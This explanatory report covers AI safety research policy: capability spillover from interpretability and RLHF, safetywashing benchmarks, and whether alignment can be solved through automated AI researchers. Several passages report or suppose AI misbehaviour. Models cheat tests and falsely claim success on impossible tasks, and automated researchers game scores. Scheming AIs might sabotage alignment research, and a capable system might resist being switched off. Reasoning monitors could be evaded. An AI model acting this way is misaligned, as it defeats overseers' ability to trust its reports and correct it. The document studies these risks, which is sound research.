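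The next day, US Treasury Secretary Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, though the account comes from only one of the two governments. Trump, who had earlier opposed regulation, said the same day that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

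Two months after the September announcement, there was still no public sign that either government had given the other a testing method, or that the incident channel was working. The commitments made in Shenzhen concern how the countries will use AI, which means both countries can keep them without sharing any research. The presidents' next chance to agree on something more specific was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

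## When publishing safety research also spreads capabilities

Whoever publishes a safety finding can't choose who reads it. Most of the worry is about capability spillover, in which safety research makes AI systems more capable. Developers may use a finding directly to build better models. A finding can also make AI products easier to sell, and the income then pays for more development. Separately, a published finding may help someone misuse an existing model.

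Sharing safety advances can conflict with limiting the spread of capabilities that have dangerous security or military uses, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures was plausibly good both for people alive today and for future generations. He was more worried about openness in source code and science, because it could tighten the race to build advanced AI. For example, a developer with a twelve-month lead can spend six months making its system safe and still finish first. If open science cuts the lead to three months, the developer has to choose between finishing the safety work and winning.

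Bostrom's distinction is hard to apply to a paper that is both safety research and science, as interpretability papers often are. Two language model designs show how other researchers can use such a paper.

### What H3 and Hyena took from interpretability

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each piece of text with every earlier piece. If the text becomes ten times as long, attention needs about a hundred times as much computation. State space models need less computation because they process a text in order and keep a running summary of it, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

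Earlier that year, researchers at Anthropic had described induction heads, components of a Transformer that detect a repeated pattern and continue it. If "Ms Okafor" appears early in a text and "Ms" appears again later, an induction head finds what followed the first "Ms" and makes "Okafor" a more likely next word. The researchers argued that induction heads account for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from examples in its input.

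In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a test for state space models. They gave small models a string of 30 symbols ending with a special marker that had also appeared earlier, and the models had to recall the symbol that had followed it the first time. Two state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), did badly. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were poor at remembering what followed a particular event and at comparing symbols from different parts of a text. They designed a new component, H3, to do both.

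The table shows the recall scores and the results on ordinary web text for larger models of about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Design | Recall test | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 24.9 |
| GSS | 6.8% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 20.6 |
| GSS with two attention layers | | 19.8 |
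| H3 with two attention layers | | 19.6 |

H3 removed most of the gap between state space models and Transformers, and a version with two attention layers outperformed the Transformer. Interpretability was only part of the reason. It helped Fu and colleagues find what state space models lacked, but the multiplication step that lets H3 compare symbols came from an older technique called linear attention. H3 also contributed little to the best result, because GSS did almost as well with two attention layers.

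Several of the same researchers then worked on a second design. In *Hyena Hierarchy*, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used recall and induction tests to identify three properties of attention that seemed to explain its success, then built a replacement that had the same properties but needed less computation. With 335 million parameters, their model matched a Transformer of the same size while using 20% less computation in training. On texts of about 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the Hyena component ran 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention. They tested it on language only in models with fewer than a billion parameters, far smaller than commercial models.

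These papers alarmed some safety researchers. Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, replied in 2023 that he knew of no real advance in capabilities from such work, especially one that had lasted as models grew.

The two designs have since had more influence than Chan's reply suggests. Tri Dao, one of the lead researchers on H3, later co-developed Mamba, a state space design that builds on H3. IBM's Granite 4.0 language models of 2025 combine Mamba layers with attention. Evo 2, a 2025 model of DNA, uses a descendant of Hyena. Research on induction heads probably made a small contribution to these systems, which also needed years of work on algorithms and hardware. Researchers could also have found the weakness in recall by ordinary testing.

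### Interpretability as a tool for better models

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) gives other examples like H3, going back to 2013, when two researchers used a new way of explaining an image classifier's decisions to build a better one. More recently, the discovery of "register tokens" improved Transformers that process images, and studies of how Transformers represent word order helped developers build models that can read much longer texts.

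Potts counts these as successes and wants more of them. He finds it harder to name a success for safety. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users excessively. People noticed this from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's internal workings to detect or fix the problem.

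This comparison may make interpretability look worse for safety than it is. Potts defines the field broadly enough to include informal analysis by engineers whose aim was always to improve their models. Safety successes are also harder to see, since a company may not announce a fault it caught before release. Still, there is not yet a track record of published interpretability research helping safety more than capabilities.

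Some methods improve both safety and capabilities. In August 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere described "persona vectors", patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as flattery or making things up. When they added the pattern for a bad trait during training and removed it afterwards, the model acquired less of that trait from bad training data. They compared this to a vaccine. A model that makes things up less often is both safer and a better product.

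### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had a much greater commercial effect than H3. In RLHF, people compare two answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then uses its predictions as the score for training the first. This lets developers train for qualities they can recognise but can't write as a formula, such as politeness or a clear explanation.

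Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, describes how he developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI as a first step in alignment. He expected it to fail on tasks too hard for people to judge, and hoped to move on to methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which use the same technical ingredients. His first project at OpenAI, in 2017, was surprisingly successful. Colleagues had applied RLHF to language models by 2019, and a follow-up project made it nearly ready for commercial use. Another team then put it into OpenAI's products, and it became part of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

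Two months later, Christiano defended the work against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until they have tried the simple solutions and seen how those fail. He also thought that RLHF had contributed little to the spread of capabilities, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted human feedback once it mattered to their income. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

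Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum where Christiano published the essay, disagreed. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, which had attracted far less attention. He believed ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, with an effect similar to investing an extra $10 billion in AI capabilities.

Christiano replied that GPT-3 had improved a lot in the meantime, and that ChatGPT was free and easy to use. After Habryka explained that he was counting $200–500 billion of total investment in AI, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised it by $10 billion, or 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much the release of ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). Christiano estimated one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen, because he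 expected much of the extra money to go to companies trying to build such systems directly. Both estimates are guesses and cover the whole product's effects, at least half of which Habryka attributed to RLHF.

Much of the disagreement depends on what would have happened without the early research. If other people would soon have invented RLHF for commercial reasons, publishing it did little harm but also less good, because alignment researchers would soon have had the method anyway. Habryka complained that people defended RLHF by saying that others would have done it, while also claiming that their own work on it made an important difference. Christiano answered that starting on RLHF earlier allowed an earlier start on whatever came next.

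He admitted that this answer was weaker than he had hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working with much smaller models than they turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and lost less than he had thought. He considered this the most convincing argument against the value of the early work.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened some users, which gave the critics some further evidence. Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that the company could not sell such a product. Others blamed poor training data. Outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, so the episode doesn't settle whether imitation would have been good enough.

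The critics were right that RLHF would matter commercially. Most large developers now use human feedback or a closely related method. No one yet knows how many weeks or months of progress the early publication of RLHF added.

### How closely safety scores follow capabilities

Developers often measure safety with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. If models score well on a safety benchmark simply because they are capable, a company can present gains in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this could happen.

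They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They combined each model's scores into a single capability score using principal component analysis, which weights the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the capability ranking with each safety ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for exactly opposite ones. If two rankings of four models differ only because two neighbours have swapped places, the correlation is 80%.

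The table shows some of their results. On every benchmark, a higher score means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
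| GPQA | Answers very difficult science questions | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to bypass its safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the first four benchmarks in the table follow general capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely connected with capability.

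How researchers calculate a score can matter as much as what the score is meant to measure. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, also rewards accuracy. In the version that Ren and colleagues break down, the first model scores 0.21 and the second about 0.05. On a large test of general knowledge, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

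Research on a benchmark doesn't necessarily make models more capable, even when the correlation is high. Large models may avoid misconceptions because they know more, and a researcher might still find a way to make a model of any size more truthful without teaching it new facts. But a high correlation makes a rising score poor evidence of such a discovery. It also suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve, so Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that persist or get worse.

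Ren and colleagues go further and conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research. Their data do not support such a broad claim. They left out interpretability and the detection of hidden faults because those areas had no established benchmarks, and a theory can be useful even if it does not predict how benchmark scores correlate.

Later events fit some of the results. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 was the kind of failure that Ren and colleagues had found to be more common in capable models. Companies now routinely quote GPQA scores as evidence of capability when they release a model, although its creators also intended it for experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than people. But the figures describe models from 2024 and earlier, and correlations can change. One set of difficult photographs may once have measured a distinct weakness in image classifiers,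 but results on it now have a 97.9% correlation with the classifiers' general accuracy. Ren and colleagues therefore recommend regular reassessment.

### Whether to keep some interpretability research private

Interpretability researchers argued about publication in 2023, partly because of H3. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as extremely dangerous, supported interpretability research but did not want all of it to remain public. He thought the field was not yet close to findings that would greatly improve AI systems, but he expected it to make them before it understood models well enough to make them safe. It would then need to work in private. He proposed a network of people from different organisations who would share results freely with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He also said it was much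 more urgent to keep direct capabilities research private.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that researchers should decide case by case whether to publish a result, weighing how much it would advance alignment against how much it would advance capabilities. They recommended publishing most work widely, but first showing results that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people. They warned that a handful of decisions would probably account for most of the good or harm. A researcher who has published five minor papers without trouble has therefore learned very little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

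Others thought the spillover was too small to justify much caution. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought the choice of research topic mattered more than the decision to publish. He told beginners to stop worrying because their first projects were very unlikely to affect capabilities. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse.

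One argument for publishing is that alignment is a smaller field than capabilities. If 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, and a published finding saves each field 100 person-years of work, alignment research gains a year and capabilities research gains about five weeks. The finding would have to save the larger field ten times as much work to cancel the benefit. This could happen if capabilities are easier to improve than alignment, or if the larger field has more people who might find a use for the finding.

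The evidence so far favours publishing most interpretability research, since even H3, the case that caused the most concern, took only a small part of its design from that research. This evidence is a less reliable guide to future work. Several participants in the debate thought that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it didn't yet explain much about how models work. If so, both its benefits and its risks will grow as it improves. The best-shot claim depends on a breakthrough, and the record of small results is least informative about breakthroughs.

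### Rules for deciding what to publish

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends that researchers try to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, not just safety scores. Its standard is that safety research should improve safety more than ordinary progress would. If a 2% gain in capability normally brings a 3% gain on some measure of safety, a new method that produces exactly those gains adds nothing beyond ordinary progress, while one that produces the same capability gain and a 10% safety gain adds 7 percentage points.

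Some researchers have published answers to a list of questions about this balance. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) answers one about how the work improves safety more than general capabilities. It says that it encourages people to consider safety before they improve capabilities, and that bad actors might misuse its ideas but the overall effect should be good. Answering such questions makes researchers state their reasoning, but they are judging their own work and usually want to publish it, so a trusted colleague who gains nothing from the publication would be a better judge.

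Measurements are harder to manipulate than written answers. Ren and colleagues want every new safety benchmark to be published with its correlation with capability. The equivalent for a new training method would be to test the same model for safety and capability before and after applying the method. Neither test would have given much warning about H3, because the induction heads paper described how existing models worked and did not change any model's performance. Its effect on capabilities depended on what uses other people later found for it.

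### Delay, restricted circles and partial release

Instead of publishing a result immediately, researchers can wait, share it with selected people, or publish only part of it. Each option makes the result harder to check and slower to reach the developers who might use it.

| Option | Effect on spillover | Cost in scrutiny | Cost in adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Postpones it | Outsiders find mistakes later | Other developers go without the method in the meantime |
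| Restricted circle | Prevents it while everyone keeps the secret | Only members can check the work | Developers outside the circle never get the method |
| Partial release | Prevents uses that depend on the missing parts | Readers can assess the argument but may be unable to reproduce the result | Developers have to rebuild the missing parts |

Delaying publication works best when researchers are waiting for a specific event, such as other companies fixing a flaw in their models. A delay is less useful for a general insight into how models work, which will help capabilities researchers just as much a year later. During that year, though, safety researchers might find a use for the insight and gain a lead.

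A larger restricted circle can check a result more thoroughly but is less likely to keep it secret. If each reader has an independent 5% chance of noticing a serious mistake, ten readers have a 40% chance of catching it, and a hundred have a 99% chance. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking the result in any year, a circle of ten has a 74% chance of keeping it secret for three years, while a circle of fifty has only a 22% chance. In practice, readers are not independent and leaks are not random, but a circle large enough to check an important result thoroughly will probably struggle to keep it secret for long.

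Restricted circles are also a poor way to develop tools. One participant in the 2023 debate compared interpretability software to cars and guns, which improved through thousands of small changes by their users. He would accept six months' faster progress in capabilities over five years if developers could then easily inspect any model's internals. Soares's network could make some of these improvements, but it would have fewer users to report problems and fewer kinds of model for testing.

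Partial release can work when the dangerous part is hard for others to rebuild, such as a trained model or a large dataset. It fails when knowing the idea is enough to reproduce the result. Fu and colleagues needed only a description of what induction heads do, so Anthropic would not have prevented H3 by withholding its own code. Similarly, a competent team could build its own version of RLHF once it knew the method worked.

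These options are most useful for intermediate findings, which safety researchers can build on before everyone else sees them. But a finished alignment method protects people only if developers use it, including developers the inventors do not trust. If the inventors share it with three companies and a fourth builds a dangerous system without it, they have avoided the spillover but lost much of the benefit. Companies also have more reason to adopt a method that improves their products, as they did with RLHF, so the methods that spread most easily may also have the largest spillover.

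A complete interpretability tool would present the same difficulty. In the 2023 debate, someone asked whether researchers should publish a tool that could explain every mechanism in a neural network in plain language. One of the strongest defenders of open publication was unsure, because he favored publishing mainly to speed up further interpretability research, and such a tool would leave little of that research to do.

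## Whether alignment can be solved once

The best-shot claim assumes that researchers can finish alignment, as Salk and Sabin finished their vaccines. If each new generation of AI systems needs its own safety research, a breakthrough protects people only until the next generation arrives.

### What "solved" could mean

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers the problem for superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than human experts at almost every intellectual task. He wants people to gain its main benefits, such as cures for diseases, without losing control to AI systems that seize power nobody meant to give them. People could avoid the problem by never building superintelligent agents. They could handle it by building them but using them only for limited tasks, such as mathematics, or under very tight restrictions. They solve it, in his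 sense, if they build the agents and can safely get the main benefits from them.

This definition is deliberately modest. A developer who solves the problem for one superintelligent system may be unable to build a more capable one safely. Carlsmith would call the problem solved even if a less careful developer's AI had already escaped and was about to cause a disaster. The table compares his definition with three stricter standards he describes.

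| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, in Carlsmith's sense | A developer can safely get the main benefits of a superintelligent system | More capable systems and other developers |
| Safety at all scales | A developer can safely build anything up to the most capable AI possible | Whether careless rivals get there first |
| Fully competitive safety | A developer can do this while keeping pace with the most careless rivals | Whether those rivals use the method |
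| Permanent safety | People never lose control of AI | Nothing |

A solution could also work only up to some level of capability. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith compares a developer's "safety range", the systems it can build safely, with its "capability frontier", the most capable system it has built. The developer is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. If a published method works for every system up to level 60 on some scale of capability, it is enough for developers at levels 40 and 55, but the developer at 55 needs a new method to move safely to 65.

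The best-shot claim holds only if the range covers every dangerous system anyone will build. A method that works for systems up to level 60 is enough only if nobody builds systems above that level. Otherwise, either the method must have no upper limit, or the first aligned systems must be able to do the rest of the research. Carlsmith hopes those first systems will help. He thinks people should not try to work out now how to align the most capable AI possible, and that the same techniques don't need to work at every level.

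### Proofs, theories and methods that improve with the model

A mathematical proof stays valid, but its usefulness for later models depends on what it covers. A proof about one model's parameters does not apply to the next model, while a proof that a training procedure always produces honest models would cover every model trained that way, including more capable ones, as long as its assumptions held. A general theory of how models learn could be nearly as durable. Engineers use the same mechanics to design bridges of very different lengths, and can calculate when a span is too long for the material. With an equivalent theory of alignment, developers could calculate when a method was about to stop working.

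The weak point of a safety proof is its assumptions. Nobody has an accepted mathematical definition of honesty for a model that discusses everything from medicine to politics, so there isn't yet a theorem to prove. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem*, calls the search for provable guarantees "silly". He would call an AI safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Carlsmith lists formal verification among the milestones worth considering, but warns that people who focus too much on provable safety may neglect less elegant methods that would work. These are objections to putting heavy effort into the search for a proof, which could still last if somebody found one.

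Other methods might improve along with the models. In debate, for example, a more capable model is better at defending a false claim, but its equally capable opponent is better at exposing it. The method keeps working as long as exposing a falsehood gets easier at least as fast as hiding one does. The human judge does not improve, so the debaters must break each question down until a person can decide it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that experts may still disagree about some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

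### Handing the work to AI researchers

Carlsmith thinks the best route is to build an AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls such an AI an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Jan Leike, whose Superalignment team at OpenAI had a similar plan. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it could then do the remaining research much faster than people could.

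Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, describe how such a plan might proceed:

1. People build a first AI researcher, Agent 0, and confirm that it is not scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own.
2. Many copies of Agent 0 work with people on methods for aligning Agent 1, which is slightly more capable.
3. They combine all their evidence into an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming.
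4. If the estimate is good enough, the developer puts Agent 1 to work on aligning Agent 2, and people do a smaller share of the research each time.

Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point where people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Under this plan, one human success could be enough even if no single method lasts, because each generation of AIs would find the methods for aligning the next. But every step has to succeed. The chance that ten in a row succeed is 60% if each has a 95% chance, and 90% if each has a 99% chance. Later steps might be safer because the AIs doing the research are more capable, or riskier because people can check less of their work.

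The plan can fail even if the developer obtains an alignment MVP. Research at the level of the best human experts may not be enough, however much of it there is. If it would be enough, the developer may still run out of time or spend too little money and computing power on it. Carlsmith considers these shortages extremely serious and says he has no clever answer to them.

The developer might also never obtain an alignment MVP. Carlsmith doubts that AIs would lack the ability for long, since he expects any AI capable of taking control to be capable of top-level alignment research too. But a scheming AI might sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly. An honest one might do poor work because alignment is a young field with few good examples to learn from, or because the developer skipped the tedious engineering that each new task requires.

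Carlsmith focuses mostly on a different difficulty, which is that people may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. He is optimistic about research that people can check with experiments or formal proofs, but less so about conceptual research, which they check mainly by thinking about it. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to find better ways to check the rest.

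Bowkis and colleagues explain how this can go wrong without any scheming. Developers train AI researchers partly on human approval, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones people don't notice. Copies of one model also share its blind spots. Ten studies that rely on the same mistaken assumption can all miss the same dangerous fault, and people who count them as independent evidence will be too confident. In most sciences, later work would expose the error, but in alignment the developer might discover it only after deploying a dangerous system.

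Current models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on programming tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of its attempts. People also find it hard to follow what automated researchers do. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes full of jargon and that researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions.

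### An early test of automated researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, examined whether the company's models could help to align themselves. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one problem, weak-to-strong training. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published a broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later gave it a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

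They studied ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
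| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five AI researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour, and received a score on three to five public benchmarks. They then tried to improve the score. They could read each other's findings but could not train the model on a more capable model's answers.

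The highest-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved results on a benchmark that the AI researchers had never seen. Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each failure to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement held. This is some evidence of transfer, though the original models had only 2 to 7 billion parameters, so even the larger ones were small by commercial standards. The AI researchers also searched for new methods on two models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Those runs suggest that developers can repeat the process on larger models, but do not show that a fix keeps working once found.

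For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. Each AI researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the people received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The automated score was also the best of about 150 attempts, and luck tends to inflate the best of many scores. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high. The results on unseen benchmarks show that luck does not fully explain the score. The study is good evidence that AI can search for fixes cheaply, but weaker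 evidence that it has better ideas than people.

The experiment closest to the plan for Agent 0 and Agent 1 used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment before Sonnet 5 began.

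The small models followed instructions less accurately after each of the ten fixes, and for five of the failures the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The check for lost ability could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by AI researchers that resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. They did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

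On sycophancy, 98% of the automated researchers' methods used the same basic technique, so adding more researchers may not give a funder many independent attempts at the problem. Sharing results seemed to help, however. The five researchers closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score when they could read each other's results, and 17.1% when Chen and colleagues stopped them from doing so, though this comes from one run of each setup.

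### Why the work might continue

Some failures cannot appear until models are capable of them. For example, a model must be able to recognise a test before it can behave well only during tests, so a method developed on a model without that ability may never have been tried on the problem. Chen and colleagues accept that their approach cannot be applied to failures too new to have a benchmark. Bowkis and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can reliably test all current alignment methods only on models less capable than people.

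Soares goes further and expects an AI to suddenly master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, well enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the good behaviour the AI learned in training will not carry over.

His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured hunger and sexual desire because these feelings led our ancestors to leave more descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand this, they invented contraception and went on enjoying food and sex rather than making reproduction their goal. Their abilities extended far beyond the conditions in which they evolved, while the connection between their desires and reproduction weakened.

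Soares expects the same of AI because many kinds of training teach a model to reason accurately, which helps with almost any task. Nothing as strong pushes it towards its developers' goals, since accurate reasoning serves other goals just as well. A capable system with other goals would also have a reason to overcome any training that taught it to accept being switched off, because it could not pursue those goals afterwards.

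In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope replies that the jump in human abilities had causes specific to evolution. Animals could pass on very little of what they learned, so humans gained enormously once culture let them pass on knowledge. AI developers already train their models on that knowledge, so they should not expect the same jump. Beren Millidge's 2024 essay, listed with other replies in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, argues that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities, partly because it is often easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Some of the disagreement depends on how closely people supervise a system. They can correct a model whose work they check every day, but a system that learned by itself for months could change a great deal before anyone noticed.

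Tests on today's models cannot settle this argument, because Soares expects alignment scores to improve before the sharp left turn, so good results are consistent with his view. He admits that this is inconvenient, and says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. His argument also leaves room for a single solution, since he regards alignment as a normal scientific problem that people could master, though he complains that almost nobody is working on the hardest part. If he is right, funders should look for a method designed to survive the sharp left turn, and give little credit to one that has only worked on current models.

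Developers can also make a method obsolete by changing how they build models. Bowkis and colleagues note that misbehaviour is often easy to catch today because models write down their intentions while they reason. A monitor that reads this text would be useless for a model that reasoned in numbers nobody could interpret.

New uses create new failures even when the model stays the same. Prompt injection mattered little when chatbots only answered questions, but it became dangerous once companies let them read email and take actions. Anthropic's blog also reports that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, so a developer may need to test a model again before using it in a team.

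### Lessons from computer security and cryptography

Computer security is an example of work that never ends. Microsoft has released monthly security updates since 2003. Attackers look for whatever the last update missed, and new products bring new flaws. Old designs can also turn out to be unsafe. In January 2018, researchers announced Spectre and Meltdown, which exploit the way processors save time by starting work before it is known to be needed. Manufacturers had used that technique for about two decades, and the flaws affected most computers in use.

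Part of alignment already resembles computer security. People who use jailbreaks and prompt injection can change tactics after each fix. Sycophancy and hallucination occur without an attacker, so a fix for them might last longer. AI developers also have an advantage over security engineers because they train the system they are worried about and can inspect its parameters. If training produced a model without the goal of escaping, it would not search for gaps in the safeguards containing it. However, security engineers can usually recover from a mistake, such as losing customers' data, whereas people might never regain control from a superintelligent system.

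Cryptography is a more hopeful example. In 1997 the US government's standards agency invited designs for a new encryption method. Researchers spent several years publicly trying to break the fifteen candidates it accepted, and in 2001 the agency adopted a design by two Belgians as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Anyone can use AES for free, and after 25 years nobody has published a practical way to break the full design. It comes close to a pure best-shot good, since this one design now protects much of the world's internet traffic.

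AES has lasted partly because defenders gain far more from extra effort than attackers do. Each extra bit in a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The previous standard, from 1977, had 56-bit keys, and by 1998 a purpose-built machine could find one in under three days. At that speed, finding a 128-bit AES key would take tens of billions of billions of years. Nobody knows of a similarly easy way to add a margin of safety to an alignment method.

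Cryptographers can also state exactly what a cipher must do and attack it for years without endangering anyone. Alignment researchers have no equally exact definition of alignment, and they cannot safely practise on a misaligned superintelligence. AES performs the same calculation on every computer, while a developer has to apply an alignment method again to each new model and may get a different result.

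Even good ciphers need maintenance. In 2014, researchers found a mistake in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, that let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a computer's memory, although the ciphers were sound. Large quantum computers, if engineers ever build them, could break RSA, a widely used cipher from the 1970s. The US standards agency NIST published replacements in 2024, and companies and governments now have to install them.

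### A prize or a permanent budget

If one solution can serve every later system, funders could pay several teams for a fixed period or offer a large prize, and stop when somebody succeeds. But a prize needs a test of success. Judges could check a proof if they agreed on its assumptions. For a method without a proof, they would have to rely on experiments with current models, and the prize might go to one that failed on the next generation. Funders could hold back part of the prize until the method had worked on several later generations, but the winners would need other money in the meantime.

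The hand-off plan would also require heavy spending for a limited time, first on human researchers and then mostly on computing. Carlsmith lists shortages of computing power, staff and money among the ways the plan could fail, so funders who favour it have reason to reserve the money in advance.

If old alignment methods keep failing on new systems, funders need a permanent budget. Suppose a new generation of systems arrives every year and a replacement method costs 100. If the current method fails on one generation in twenty, replacements cost an average of 5 a year. If it fails on every second generation, the average is 50. Even in the first case, funders can't wait for a failure before hiring, because developers may deploy the new system long before a new team is ready. Funders have to pay people to test every generation and be ready to start on a replacement.

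Automation could make the routine part of this work cheap. Five AI researchers working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 per failure, or $9,600 for all ten, plus the computing used to train and test the models. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the benchmarks, so more of a permanent budget could go towards finding new failures and ways to measure them.

The best-shot rule could still hold within each generation of models if developers need only the best method available at the time. But the approach that comes second on this year's models may work best on next year's, so a funder who expects the contest to repeat has a reason to keep some of the losing teams together.

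## What happens when safety methods are moved to new models

A safety method may have to transfer to a larger or later model from the same family, a model from a different company, or a model with a different architecture (the basic design of its calculations). Researchers have tried all three kinds of transfer, mostly with small models.

Knowing how a safety tool was built can help with a new model even when the tool itself doesn't work on it. For example, a detector built for one model may be useless on another, but a researcher can repeat the procedure to build a new one.

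### From a small model to a larger relative

A language model represents each piece of text it reads as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of increases and decreases in these numbers. A probe measures how strongly that pattern is present, for instance to detect a harmful request. A steering vector is a pattern that researchers add to the activation to change what the model does, for instance to make it answer in French.

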